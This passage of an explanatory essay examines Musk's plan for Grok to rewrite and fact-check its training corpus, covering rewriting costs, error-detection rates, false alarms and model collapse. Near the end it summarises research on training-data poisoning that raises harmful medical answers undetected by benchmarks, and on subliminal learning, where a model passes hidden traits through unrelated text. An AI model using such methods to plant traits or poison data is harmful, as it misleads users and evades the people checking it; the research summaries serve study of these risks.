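Roberts and colleagues tested something closer to Musk's plan, in which a model improves the text it learned from. They trained a rewriter on a fixed collection of 5 billion tokens, had it rephrase the collection, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original and rephrased text. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model predicted unfamiliar text better than the best model trained on the original text alone. The rewriter was also trained on 1,000 documents rephrased by a stronger model, but it could have learned few new facts from them.

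This partly answers the objection that Grok can't improve a corpus if it learned from the same garbage. A rewriter can make a text easier to learn from without having any information beyond what the text contains. But the researchers measured how well the new model predicted text, not whether it repeated fewer falsehoods. If a corpus always gives the wrong year for the bridge, a rewriter trained on it can't supply the right one.

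### What the rewriting would cost

The compute needed to rewrite a corpus depends mostly on how much text the model reads and how much reasoning it generates for each page. Let N be the number of active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process each token, and let D be the number of tokens in the source corpus. Many large models activate only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Arcee's Trinity Large, for example, activates 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters.

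Reading or writing one token takes a model with N active parameters about 2N arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6N per token, because working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Pretraining on the whole corpus of D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

To rewrite the corpus at equal length, the model reads D tokens and writes D tokens. Suppose that it also goes through r tokens of reasoning or retrieved evidence for every source token. The total is

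2ND + 2ND + 2NDr = 2ND(2 + r).

If the rewriter and the new model are the same size, the cost of rewriting as a multiple of the cost of training is

2ND(2 + r) / 6ND = (2 + r) / 3.

With r = 0, this gives the same cost per rewritten token as the formula Roberts and colleagues use for rephrasing. The table shows how the multiple grows with r and how it changes if the developer rewrites only the 5% of the corpus that contains the most facts.

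| Extra tokens per source token (r) | Rewriting everything | Rewriting 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 34 | 1.7 |

Simple rephrasing thus adds about two-thirds to the compute needed for training, while checking everything with r = 10 makes the rewriting take four times as much compute as the training. Even r = 10 isn't very thorough, because it allows only 7,500 words of evidence and reasoning for a page of 750 words, or about 1,000 tokens. Grokipedia cites about 22 sources per 1,000 words on heavily revised subjects, so a 750-word page would have about 16. Reading just 1,000 tokens from each would bring r to 16 and the rewriting to six times the training compute, before the model had done any reasoning.

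Rewriting only 5% of the text at r = 10 would add a fifth to the compute needed for training. With as much compute as one full training run, the rewriter could process 58 extra tokens for every source token it rewrites. The 5% is an assumption, but encyclopedias, reference works and textbooks are obvious places to start.

The developer also has to find that text. If a model as large as the rewriter read the whole corpus to choose the passages, the reading alone would take 2ND of compute, which is a third of the training run and more than the rewriting at r = 10. A classifier 100 times smaller would need only about 0.3% of the training compute, and developers already use small classifiers to rate web pages. The larger drawback is that the other 95% of the corpus would keep its mistakes. Grok might correct the bridge's date in an encyclopedia, but the new model would still be trained on forum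 posts and copied articles that give the old date. xAI could give the corrected pages more weight by repeating them or, as the Kimi results suggest, by restating them in several ways.

The estimate leaves out some of the computation. A checker of the same size that read each source and its rewrite would add another 0.67 for the full corpus, and every failed attempt would require more writing and checking. Searching for evidence would also add to the total, and long inputs take more than 2N operations per token. But the developer could use the same rewritten corpus for several models, or use a smaller rewriter. A rewriter with a tenth of the active parameters would need a tenth of the computation, though it would probably also contain less knowledge.

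Counting operations also understates the time needed, because chips write text less efficiently than they train on it. During training, a chip processes many tokens at once, but a rewriter has to produce its tokens one after another, and the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Roberts and colleagues note that their formula assumes large batches and short texts, which reduce this problem. For the same r, evidence takes less time than reasoning, because a model can read many tokens in parallel but has to write its reasoning token by token.

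Measured speeds give a better estimate of the time needed. Niklaus and colleagues used a rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters to produce 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. They estimate that REWIRE, which uses a much larger model and reasoning, would need about 352,000 chip-hours for 400 billion tokens. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would take 8.8 million chip-hours, or just under four days on 100,000 chips. A process ten times slower would take about five weeks. Grok probably takes more computing to run than REWIRE's model, and a serious search for evidence would add time, but these times are manageable for a company that trains models on this scale.

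### The part without a precedent

Of the four operations in Musk's procedure, adding context and supplying missing information have some precedent. DataOrchestra's most ambitious form of cleaning adds explanations and relevant knowledge to educational text, and REWIRE fills out thin pages with the rewriting model's own knowledge. Developers also delete a lot of text, but they remove whole documents or lines of advertising, not individual claims. Selecting, splitting and rewriting text and training on the result are now ordinary engineering, but there is no published precedent for changing the claims in documents across a corpus because a model labels them wrong.

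Researchers have studied that task on single claims. *CECOR* (2026) describes a model trained to rewrite false claims, with a reward for versions that agree with the evidence, stay close to the original and read well. The claims come from datasets where they are already labeled as refuted, and the reward relies on evidence supplied with each claim. A model rewriting a whole corpus would itself have to find both the false claims and the evidence, and how well models can do that is a separate question.

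Among pretraining researchers, Tan and colleagues come closest to Musk's plan because they use a strong model to improve what a weaker one learns from its corpus. But they rewrote text only to make it safer. To make a model more factual, they left the text unchanged and had a judge compare the model's continuations of a document with the human author's. The model's average score on factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6. The researchers acknowledge that human text can be wrong, but they instruct the judge to treat the author's version as accurate, while also allowing it to use its general knowledge. Musk assumes that the human text needs correcting, and xAI hasn't said what Grok would check its corrections against.

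## Can a model tell which statements in its training text are wrong?

A language model can find many of the errors in its training text, especially where two passages contradict each other or where it can look up evidence. It is much worse at finding errors that most of its sources share. It also flags some true statements as false. True statements far outnumber false ones in most text worth keeping, so even with a fairly low rate of false alarms, a model that rewrites what it flags can add more errors than it removes. Fact-checking also can't determine which true statements a page should include.

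### The circularity objection

The objection that Grok learned from the same garbage it is supposed to remove can be set out in four steps:

1. Grok's knowledge comes almost entirely from its training text.
2. Where that text is wrong, Grok has learned the error.
3. To recognise a false statement, Grok has to compare it with what it has learned.
4. Grok will therefore accept the errors it shares with the text, and the next model will learn them again.

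There is some evidence that models repeat the mistakes in their training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model tested answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. This is consistent with the idea that models that imitate human text better also imitate its mistakes better. Today's models are far more capable, but they still begin by imitating text.

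However, sources often disagree, and then a model doesn't have to learn the wrong version. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, though smaller models showed no such preference. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any size. (A different false rule, in another experiment, did lose out to the truth.)

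If this carries over to ordinary text, Grok should have learned to discount a wrong date that appears on one website, but not a myth that thousands of sites repeat in the same form. The myth is more valuable to correct because it affects far more answers.

The third step is the weakest. A model checking a page can reason about it, compare it with other documents, or search for evidence instead of relying on its first impression of each sentence.

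### Checking by reasoning alone

Early attempts to have models correct themselves went badly. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems had fallen from 95.5% to 89%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 41.8%, as it often replaced a right answer with a plausible wrong one. Accuracy rose when the researchers used the correct answers to tell the models when to stop, which showed that the models could produce better answers but couldn't judge which ones needed changing.

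These results are three years old and concern a model reviewing its own work. A corpus is mostly other people's work, which makes the task easier. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on the same errors in their own output and in outside text. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text. xAI could therefore have a fresh copy of Grok check each rewrite as if it were an outside document.

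The closest test of whether a model can find errors in human writing from memory comes from the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) planted wrong names, dates, units and other mistakes in newspaper articles and asked GPT-5.4 to mark them without consulting sources. About 79% of the words it marked were wrong (its precision), but it found only 39% of the wrong words (its recall). Eleven out of twelve articles contained a planted error, so in ordinary text, where errors are much rarer, a larger share of the marked words would not be errors.

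The F1 score was only 16.9% on 147 real errors that Nikkei had corrected after publication. These errors were probably harder than average to detect, since Nikkei's editors had missed them. GPT-5.4 did best when the surrounding text revealed the mistake, and much worse when it had to know a fact about the world. It was also fairly good at noticing absurd quantities, such as a record human body weight of 635 grams instead of 635 kilograms.

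### Comparing sources and looking things up

When two statements contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so a model can detect an error without already knowing which statement is true. This is the best reply to the circularity objection. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep et al., 2025) describes a system that takes a single fact from Wikipedia, searches the rest of the encyclopedia for related passages, and looks up unfamiliar terms. It then scores the fact from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to conflict with something else in the encyclopedia.

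Wikipedia's article on the Brazilian architect Oscar Niemeyer said that his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936. Costa's own article said he was born on 27 February 1902, which would have made him 34. Neither statement looks wrong on its own, so a reader has to compare them and do the subtraction to see the problem.

The Stanford researchers applied the system to 700 facts chosen at random. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 as real contradictions. This means at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts conflict with another, or between 38 million and 122 million statements. The system can miss contradictions, so the true share may be higher.

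The other 21 flags were false alarms, about 3% of the facts in which people confirmed no contradiction. The system often confuses people or things that share a name. It also sometimes treats a rounded figure as an error, or scholars' differing interpretations as a contradiction. On a separate test set with a much larger share of contradictions, the system was right 69.3% of the time. Its AUROC was 75.1%, meaning it would score a randomly chosen contradictory fact higher than a randomly chosen consistent one about three times out of four. The researchers used GPT-4o, now an old model, and a current one would presumably do better.

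A model that searches the web can also use evidence from outside the corpus. Bayer (2025), in *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, asked ChatGPT 5 every day for a month to find at least one error in that day's featured article. Volunteers give featured status to only 0.1% of articles, after careful review. ChatGPT found a genuine error in 28 of the 31 articles. One was the number of floors in a New York skyscraper, which a vandal had changed five years earlier. Of the 56 errors ChatGPT alleged, Bayer confirmed 38, rejected 13 and left five unresolved. This is good evidence against the strong form of the circularity objection.

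But looking up a claim only helps if there is a source that confirms or refutes it. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked about 20,000 claims from encyclopedia articles that models had written from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that the checkers could confirm fell from 94% to 56%, while the share they could show to be false stayed below 2%, and the rest were unverifiable. A corpus of the whole web is full of such unverifiable claims, on subjects like village football clubs, old software and people's grandparents. If Grok deleted every claim it couldn't confirm, the next model would lose a lot of true information, but deleting only the claims it could refute would leave many errors in the corpus.

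A checker must also recognise when it needs to search. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess 217 academic papers that had been retracted or were subject to similar concerns, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned the retractions or concerns. ChatGPT 4o-mini is a small model, and a current model told to check for retractions would catch many of them. But a retracted paper usually reads like any other, so a model may not realise that it needs to check.

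### Would several checkers help?

Models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much a company would gain by asking several of them and accepting the majority's verdict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The circularity objection therefore applies in part to other developers' models too, perhaps because they learn from much of the same web text.

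*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which answer was correct.

Checking claims repeatedly against evidence works better. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 real claims, using evidence collected by professional fact-checkers and mixed with irrelevant passages. A small model with 9 billion parameters chose the right verdict for 186 claims, and taking the majority of five readings raised that to 196. Having some copies of the model propose evidence and another audit it did about as well when used to revise the first verdicts. This procedure corrected more verdicts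 than it spoiled, but it overturned four or five of every hundred correct ones. A frontier model would probably make fewer mistakes, but revision would still spoil some correct verdicts while fixing wrong ones.

### How many false alarms are too many?

Suppose Grok checks a collection of 1,000 statements, of which 30 are false. If it catches 80% of the false statements and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, it catches 24 errors, misses 6, and flags about 49 of the 970 true statements. If it then fixes every error it caught and introduces an error into every true statement it flagged, the rewritten collection contains about 55 errors, nearly twice as many as before.

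In general, let p be the share of statements that are false, c the share of those that the checker catches, f the share of true statements that it wrongly flags, and s the share of wrongly flagged statements that the rewrite spoils. The share of false statements afterwards is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)fs.

The rewrite makes no difference overall when the errors it removes equal the errors it adds, so that pc = (1 − p)fs. Solving for f gives the break-even rate of false flags:

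f = pc / ((1 − p)s).

With p = 0.03, c = 0.8 and s = 1, this is 0.024 / 0.97, or about 2.5%. A checker that flags a larger share of the true statements makes the collection worse.

Grok might not introduce an error into every correct statement it flags as wrong. For example, if it has to find a source before changing a statement, it will leave some of these correct statements unchanged. The table shows how much this helps.

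| Wrongly flagged statements spoiled (s) | Errors per 1,000 after rewriting, if f = 5% | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 30 | 4.9% |
| 25% | 18 | 9.9% |
| 10% | 11 | 24.7% |

The break-even rate also depends on how accurate the original text is. On a website where 10% of statements are false, the checker could wrongly flag almost 9% of the true ones before it did net harm. In Wikipedia's articles on drugs, where about 0.3% of statements were wrong, the limit would be 0.24%. Rewriting is therefore riskiest on the most accurate pages, yet Grokipedia started with popular, well-checked articles.

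Grok could leave fewer errors by flagging only the clearest cases than by checking more thoroughly. If it caught 40% of the errors and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the true statements, the 1,000 statements would end up with about 23 errors, compared with 55 after the more thorough check. Most of the original errors would survive, so the corpus would be modestly cleaner but far from the error-free one Musk promised.

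When s = 1, a system breaks even if it is right about half of the statements it flags. The Stanford system is barely above break-even, with 23 good flags and 21 bad ones. Its actual position is worse, because a contradiction doesn't show which statement is wrong. If the flagged fact was the true one in just two of the 23 cases and Grok changed it anyway, the rewrite would do more harm than good. Bayer's experiment is well above break-even, with 38 good flags and 13 bad ones, probably in part because the model only had to report the errors it was surest of.

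Bayer also decided how to fix each error himself, whereas Grok would have to write the corrections. Even a person's corrections can go wrong. After ChatGPT objected to a sentence about two British coins, Bayer rewrote it, and another editor complained that the new version introduced a doubt that wasn't in the source.

The formula also leaves out errors that Grok might add to sentences it never flagged. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard by the company Vectara, which tests how often models add claims that a given document doesn't support. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Having Grok change only the flagged sentences and copy everything else exactly would avoid most of these errors.

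### A date, a cause and a fact about a burglar

Dates suit the method best because a date has one right value, which other documents usually record. For almost 13 years, a summary box in Wikipedia's article on John Bullock Clark, a Confederate politician, gave the end of his last term as 10 May 1865. ChatGPT flagged the error because the Confederate Congress had adjourned for good on 18 March, the date given in the article's own text.

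But a model can still get dates wrong. In the same reply about Clark, ChatGPT wrongly objected to the date his term began, and another editor cited a printed book that contradicted ChatGPT. In an article on redshift, which astronomers use to measure distance, it suggested changing 1988 to 1998 in a sentence about observations of exploding stars. The famous result appeared in 1998, but the sentence was about when the observations began, and one of the teams had started in 1988. An automatic rewrite would have replaced the correct date with a more familiar but incorrect one.

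For the claim that war reparations caused Hitler's rise to power, a checker can confirm that the Allies demanded reparations from Germany and that the Nazi vote grew enormously between 1928 and 1932. It can't confirm "caused" in the same way, because historians who agree on the dates and figures disagree about how much reparations mattered compared with the Depression or the failures of other parties. Grok could sensibly rewrite the sentence to say who holds this view and who disputes it, but it would first have to recognise that the evidence is divided. Automated checkers have been bad at this. Pavlíček and colleagues report that in a recent competition using the same kind of claims, no system scored above 0.1 where the right verdict was "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence".

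The method doesn't help with the last kind of sentence. Suppose a local news story about a burglary correctly says that the man arrested was born abroad. A fact-checker would approve the story with or without that detail, but some readers would take it as a hint that his origin had something to do with the crime. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that a checker should consider what people normally infer from a statement, because a claim can be misleading even if it is literally true and follows logically from true premises. That would help with sentences that invite a definite false conclusion, but readers of the burglary story will infer different things, and some will infer nothing.

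### Why relevance needs its own rule

A fact-checker compares a claim with evidence to decide whether it is true. An editor deciding whether to include the claim also has to consider what the page is for, what its readers already know, and what else would have to be cut. Suppose a checker has verified 20 facts about a politician and a short profile has room for five. There are 15,504 ways to choose them. Every such profile would pass a perfect fact-check, but some would read like campaign leaflets and others like attacks.

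A model can find missing information if someone gives it a standard of completeness. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) deals with news previews that are accurate but give a different impression from the full story because they omit something important, and it uses the full story as the standard. An encyclopedia article or history book has no fuller version that is generally accepted as complete. Grok could compare a page with everything else written on the subject, but it would then be relying on the sources whose judgement Musk distrusts.

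One editor who discussed Bayer's experiment thought such tools were useful for finding inconsistencies but bad at judging how much weight to give different sources. True but irrelevant facts can also mislead models. In tests on six open-weight models, *MisleadQA* (2026) found that a true statement about the wrong time, place or group often led a model to a wrong answer on a question it otherwise got right. This happened even when the model, asked separately, correctly classified the statement as irrelevant. The statements were in the prompt, not the training text, so the result doesn't measure how much harm they would do in a corpus.

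In pretraining, however, a selection of true facts can teach a model a false pattern. For example, 1,000 true stories about burglaries might include 100 in which the burglar was born abroad. Editors might mention the birthplace in 80% of those stories but in only 5% of the other 900. The corpus would then contain 80 statements that a burglar was born abroad and 45 that he was born locally, and a checker would find nothing to correct because all 125 are true. Since pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text, the model would learn to expect a foreign country after "the burglar was born" 64% of the time, although only 10% of the burglars were born abroad.

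The distortion could also go the other way. If editors leave out birthplaces mainly when the burglar is foreign, a real difference between groups could disappear from the corpus, which is the kind of omission Musk suspects. The remedy for both distortions is a rule to mention birthplaces in all such stories or in none. A model could apply that rule more consistently than thousands of human editors, and outsiders could check whether it did if xAI published the rule and the rewritten text.

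Musk also called for "divisive facts." A fact-checker can test whether a statement is true, but whether it is divisive depends on whom it annoys, which has little to do with whether it helps a reader understand the subject. Some articles do omit unwelcome facts that belong in them. To find those facts, Grok would need a standard for inclusion that doesn't depend on which side a fact annoys.

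## What does training on model-written text do to accuracy?

Adding model-written text to human text barely harms the next model's accuracy, but replacing human text with it, generation after generation, can do a lot of damage. Musk's phrase "retrain on that" sounds like replacement. But xAI would probably train only a handful of Groks this way, so the random losses most of the research describes would be small. Errors that Grok consistently makes in the same direction are the bigger danger, because more text doesn't average them out.

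### Model collapse in the simplest case

Model collapse is the gradual loss of accuracy and variety in a series of models when each learns from the output of the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish two stages in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases, the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output has little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

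The simplest example needs no neural network. Start with a normal distribution (the bell curve), such as the heights of adults, and repeat three steps:

1. Draw n samples from the current distribution.
2. Compute their mean m and their variance, v = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − m)².
3. Use the normal distribution with that mean and variance as the new model, and draw the next samples from it.

The variance in step 2 comes out slightly too small on average, because m is the centre of these particular samples and lies closer to them than the true mean does. The expected value is

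E[v_new] = (1 − 1/n) v_old,

a standard result that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, restate for the first round of fitting. After k rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵏ times the original. With n = 100 and k = 100, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The tails shrink much faster than the variance. When the variance falls to 37% of its original value, the standard deviation falls to about 60%. A height three of the original standard deviations above the mean used to occur in one in 740 people, and now occurs in about one in three million. This assumes that the mean stays the same, but it also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over the 100 rounds, and nothing corrects the drift.

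Dividing by n − 1 in step 2 removes the shrinkage on average, and Shumailov and colleagues use that version in their theorem. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance still goes to zero. The average stays constant only because the variance grows greatly in a few runs while it shrinks in most. In a typical run of 100 rounds with n = 100, the variance falls to about 36% of its starting value.

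Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue every passage, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

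The jackrabbit example makes the result look worse than the measurements do. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that in an earlier version of the paper containing that example, the prediction error rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

### Rare facts and minority views

Suppose a corpus of n sentences mentions a fact once, and a model that reproduces every frequency perfectly writes n new sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, again about 37%. If none does, no later model in the series can recover the fact.

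Suresh and colleagues derive a formula for how long a word survives this process. It gives the following chances that a word is still in use:

| Occurrences in the original | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

The time a word takes to disappear is roughly proportional to how often it occurred at the start. Common knowledge therefore lasts a very long time, but a village's founding date or a drug's uncommon side effect might be lost in the first few rounds. Real models may do worse than the table shows, since they don't always learn a fact they have seen once. Generating text at a low temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely words, can also speed up the loss.

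Training on model-written text can remove minority views in the same way it removes rare facts. Shumailov and colleagues note that low-probability events often matter to marginalised groups, and *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that communities who speak languages with little text online may be affected earlier and more severely. Whether a view is left-wing or right-wing, it is more likely to be lost if fewer documents express it, and that includes some views that Musk thinks the media suppress. If Grok wrote a new corpus from memory alone, it would probably lose many of the unpopular facts he wants to restore.

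### Adding model text instead of replacing human text

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), the main reply to Shumailov and colleagues, argued that developers don't throw away their old data whenever they train a new model. The researchers trained series of small language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers then trained the next model from scratch.

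When the new stories replaced the old ones, prediction error rose from round to round. When the researchers added the new stories to everything before them, it stayed level or fell. The larger amount of text doesn't explain this, because a purely model-written collection that grew at the same rate still made the models worse, though more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment is about the value of keeping the original text, whoever wrote it.)

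Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a precise version of the result for linear regression, where a model fits d coefficients to T examples per round and each example contains random noise with variance σ². After n rounds, the error is

- σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n, if new data replace the old;
- σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), if new data join the old.

When data accumulates, the newest batch in round i is only 1/i of all the data, so its noise adds 1/i² of the original squared error. The sum in the second line therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, replacing the data has multiplied the original squared error by 10, while accumulating it has multiplied that error by 1.55.

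Rare details can disappear even when the average error is bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with an image generator trained on faces, accumulating data preserved the main differences between people, but the generator no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories.

Turgeman and Tirer studied a more realistic case, in which each new batch mixes real and generated data and nobody can tell which is which. They proved that, for normal distributions, the estimates eventually converge to the true values if each batch includes a fixed share of new real data, however small. But once more than half of each batch is generated, the estimate of the mean improves more slowly, and its rate of improvement approaches zero as the share of real data approaches zero. A developer who can train for only a finite number of rounds should therefore still want plenty of human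 text.

### Random errors and errors that lean one way

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion. They also used linear regression, but with synthetic data that follow a slightly wrong rule. If p is the synthetic share of the data and c² measures how far the wrong rule is from the right one, the error with a large number n of examples is approximately

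σ²d / n + p²c².

Collecting more data shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't affect the second. The researchers conclude that even 1% synthetic data can lead to collapse, by which they mean that larger training sets eventually stop helping. At 1%, however, the second term is only 0.0001c², which would matter only to a developer whose other errors were already tiny. The term rises to 0.25c² when half the data are synthetic and c² when all of them are.

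The two results are compatible. In the model used by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the synthetic data contain fresh random noise in each round, which larger samples average out. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a fixed error, which they don't. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers and think that researchers often disagree because they use different ones. They consider full replacement "highly unrealistic" and expect no catastrophe, though they do expect some rare data to disappear. (Schaeffer also worked on the earlier reply, so this is not a neutral referee's verdict.)

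The same distinction applies to ordinary text. Suppose N articles estimate the size of a crowd. Each estimate has an independent random error with variance s², and all of them share an error b. The expected squared error of their average is

b² + s²/N.

If 1,000 articles estimate the same quantity with random errors of typically 10%, the average of their estimates will be off by only about 0.3%. If Grok then rewrites all the articles and lowers every estimate by 2%, the average will be about 2% too low, and adding another million articles rewritten the same way won't correct it.

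Human authors share errors too, since they copy from one another and often belong to the same professions or political camps. But there are many of them, so some of their biases cancel out. Under Musk's plan, a single model would rewrite all their texts, so its biases could spread through the whole corpus.

That could also improve accuracy. The formula from Dohmatob and colleagues treats human data as the standard, so it counts every departure from them as an error, even a correction. To judge a rewrite, one has to measure both versions against the truth. If human text is off by h on some question and rewritten text by g, a model trained on a share p of rewritten text ends up off by about

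(1 − p)h + pg.

More rewriting makes the next model more accurate when Grok's bias (g) is smaller than the bias in the human text (h), as when thousands of websites repeat a myth that Grok would correct. If Grok's bias is larger, more rewriting makes the next model less accurate.

### What an outside checker adds

Checking model-written text before training on it can prevent collapse, as long as the checker contributes information that the model lacks. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its first answer was accurate to within 1% in 20.2% of cases. When it produced 50 candidates, it often generated an accurate answer but failed to select it. At least one candidate was accurate to within 1% in 60.4% of cases, but the one the model rated most likely was that accurate in only 19.2%.

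An imperfect checker can be good enough. Feng and colleagues prove, for an idealised problem with two possible answers and unlimited data, that the next model learns the right rule if the correct examples that pass the check outnumber the wrong ones. A stronger model can also be a worse checker. Llama 2's news summaries gave worse results when Llama 3 selected the best ones than when Llama 2 did.

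Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the checker is biased in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In one experiment, they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits became badly degraded without a checker, but with one they eventually looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real examples.

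Yi and colleagues' theory covers linear regression with a checker that accepts only examples close enough to its own estimate. In the first rounds, the checker filters out random noise and accuracy improves. Over many rounds, the model converges on the checker's estimate, which they call its "knowledge center". If that estimate is wrong, the gains stop and may reverse. Making the checker stricter changes how fast the model converges, but not the final result.

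If Grok checks its own rewrites from memory, successive versions will tend towards what Grok already rates as true. Outside evidence could change this, but only to the extent that Grok rates the source as reliable.

### Which text would the plan replace?

Most experiments on model collapse let a model write freely, whereas Musk wants Grok to rewrite existing documents. This makes a single pass much safer. Because Grok would work from the source document, a rare fact can't disappear just because the model never happened to mention it. Grok would have to remove it, perhaps because it couldn't confirm it. But rare facts are the hardest to confirm, so they may still be the first to disappear.

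The greater risk comes from repeating the process. If xAI trains the next model only on the rewritten corpus and then has that model rewrite the corpus again, the losses compound. If each pass drops 2% of the remaining rare facts, about 10% are gone after five passes. If each pass drops 10%, about 41% are gone. These rates are only illustrations, because researchers don't seem to have tested repeated rewriting of real documents.

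Five passes are more realistic than 100, because xAI's foundation models have gone from V6 to V9 since July 2025, and rewriting a whole corpus would probably slow the company down. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, under the simplest model of random loss, total collapse would take trillions of generations for web-scale text, so Grok will not reach it.

xAI could also stop the losses from compounding by keeping the original documents and having every new Grok start from them. Storage is cheap, and large AI companies already have plenty of text from before chatbots became common. But the protection that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found comes from training on the originals, and this would bring back the errors that Musk wants to delete. Keeping them only as material for rewriting protects the facts in them from repeated editing. It doesn't protect the next model from a mistake that Grok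 makes every time.

### How little false text matters?

False text can matter even when it makes up a tiny share of a corpus. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues (2025), who put medical misinformation into a language model's training data. The misinformation made up 0.001% of the data, yet harmful responses to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%. The model's scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change.

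In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, which is a lot of text about one branch of medicine. If accurate text on the subject made up 0.002% of the corpus, a third of what the model read about it would be false. The false text's share of the whole corpus is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Errors that Grok scatters at random over millions of subjects should do less harm than the same number concentrated on a few.

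A rewriting model's errors could well be concentrated, because it would make the same mistake on every page about a subject. If an obscure subject has only three pages, Grok might introduce the same error into all three, removing the right answer from the next model's training data.

The benchmark result also weakens Gary Marcus's suggestion that lower scores might deter Musk from training on altered text, because scores may not change if the alterations concern only a few political or medical subjects.

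Alber and colleagues detected harmful answers by checking answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Few subjects outside biomedicine have such a database.

### Can a rewriter pass on its own traits?

A model can sometimes pass on a trait to another model through text unrelated to that trait, an effect Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains, they told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. The numbers contained no reference to cats, but the student sometimes acquired the teacher's preference for them. The effect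 appeared reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

Subliminal learning requires the teacher and the student to start from the same model, or nearly the same one. The numbers presumably contain slight statistical patterns that depend on the teacher's weights, and only a student with similar weights responds to them in the same way. The 2026 paper, as its title indicates, attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may occur under even narrower conditions.

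A new foundation model normally starts from random weights, so it shouldn't pick up hidden traits from a corpus rewritten by an older Grok. Such traits could pass on in post-training, however, if Grok 4.5 wrote any of the examples that turned a copy of itself into Grok 4.6, because the model that wrote the examples and the model trained on them would have had the same starting point.

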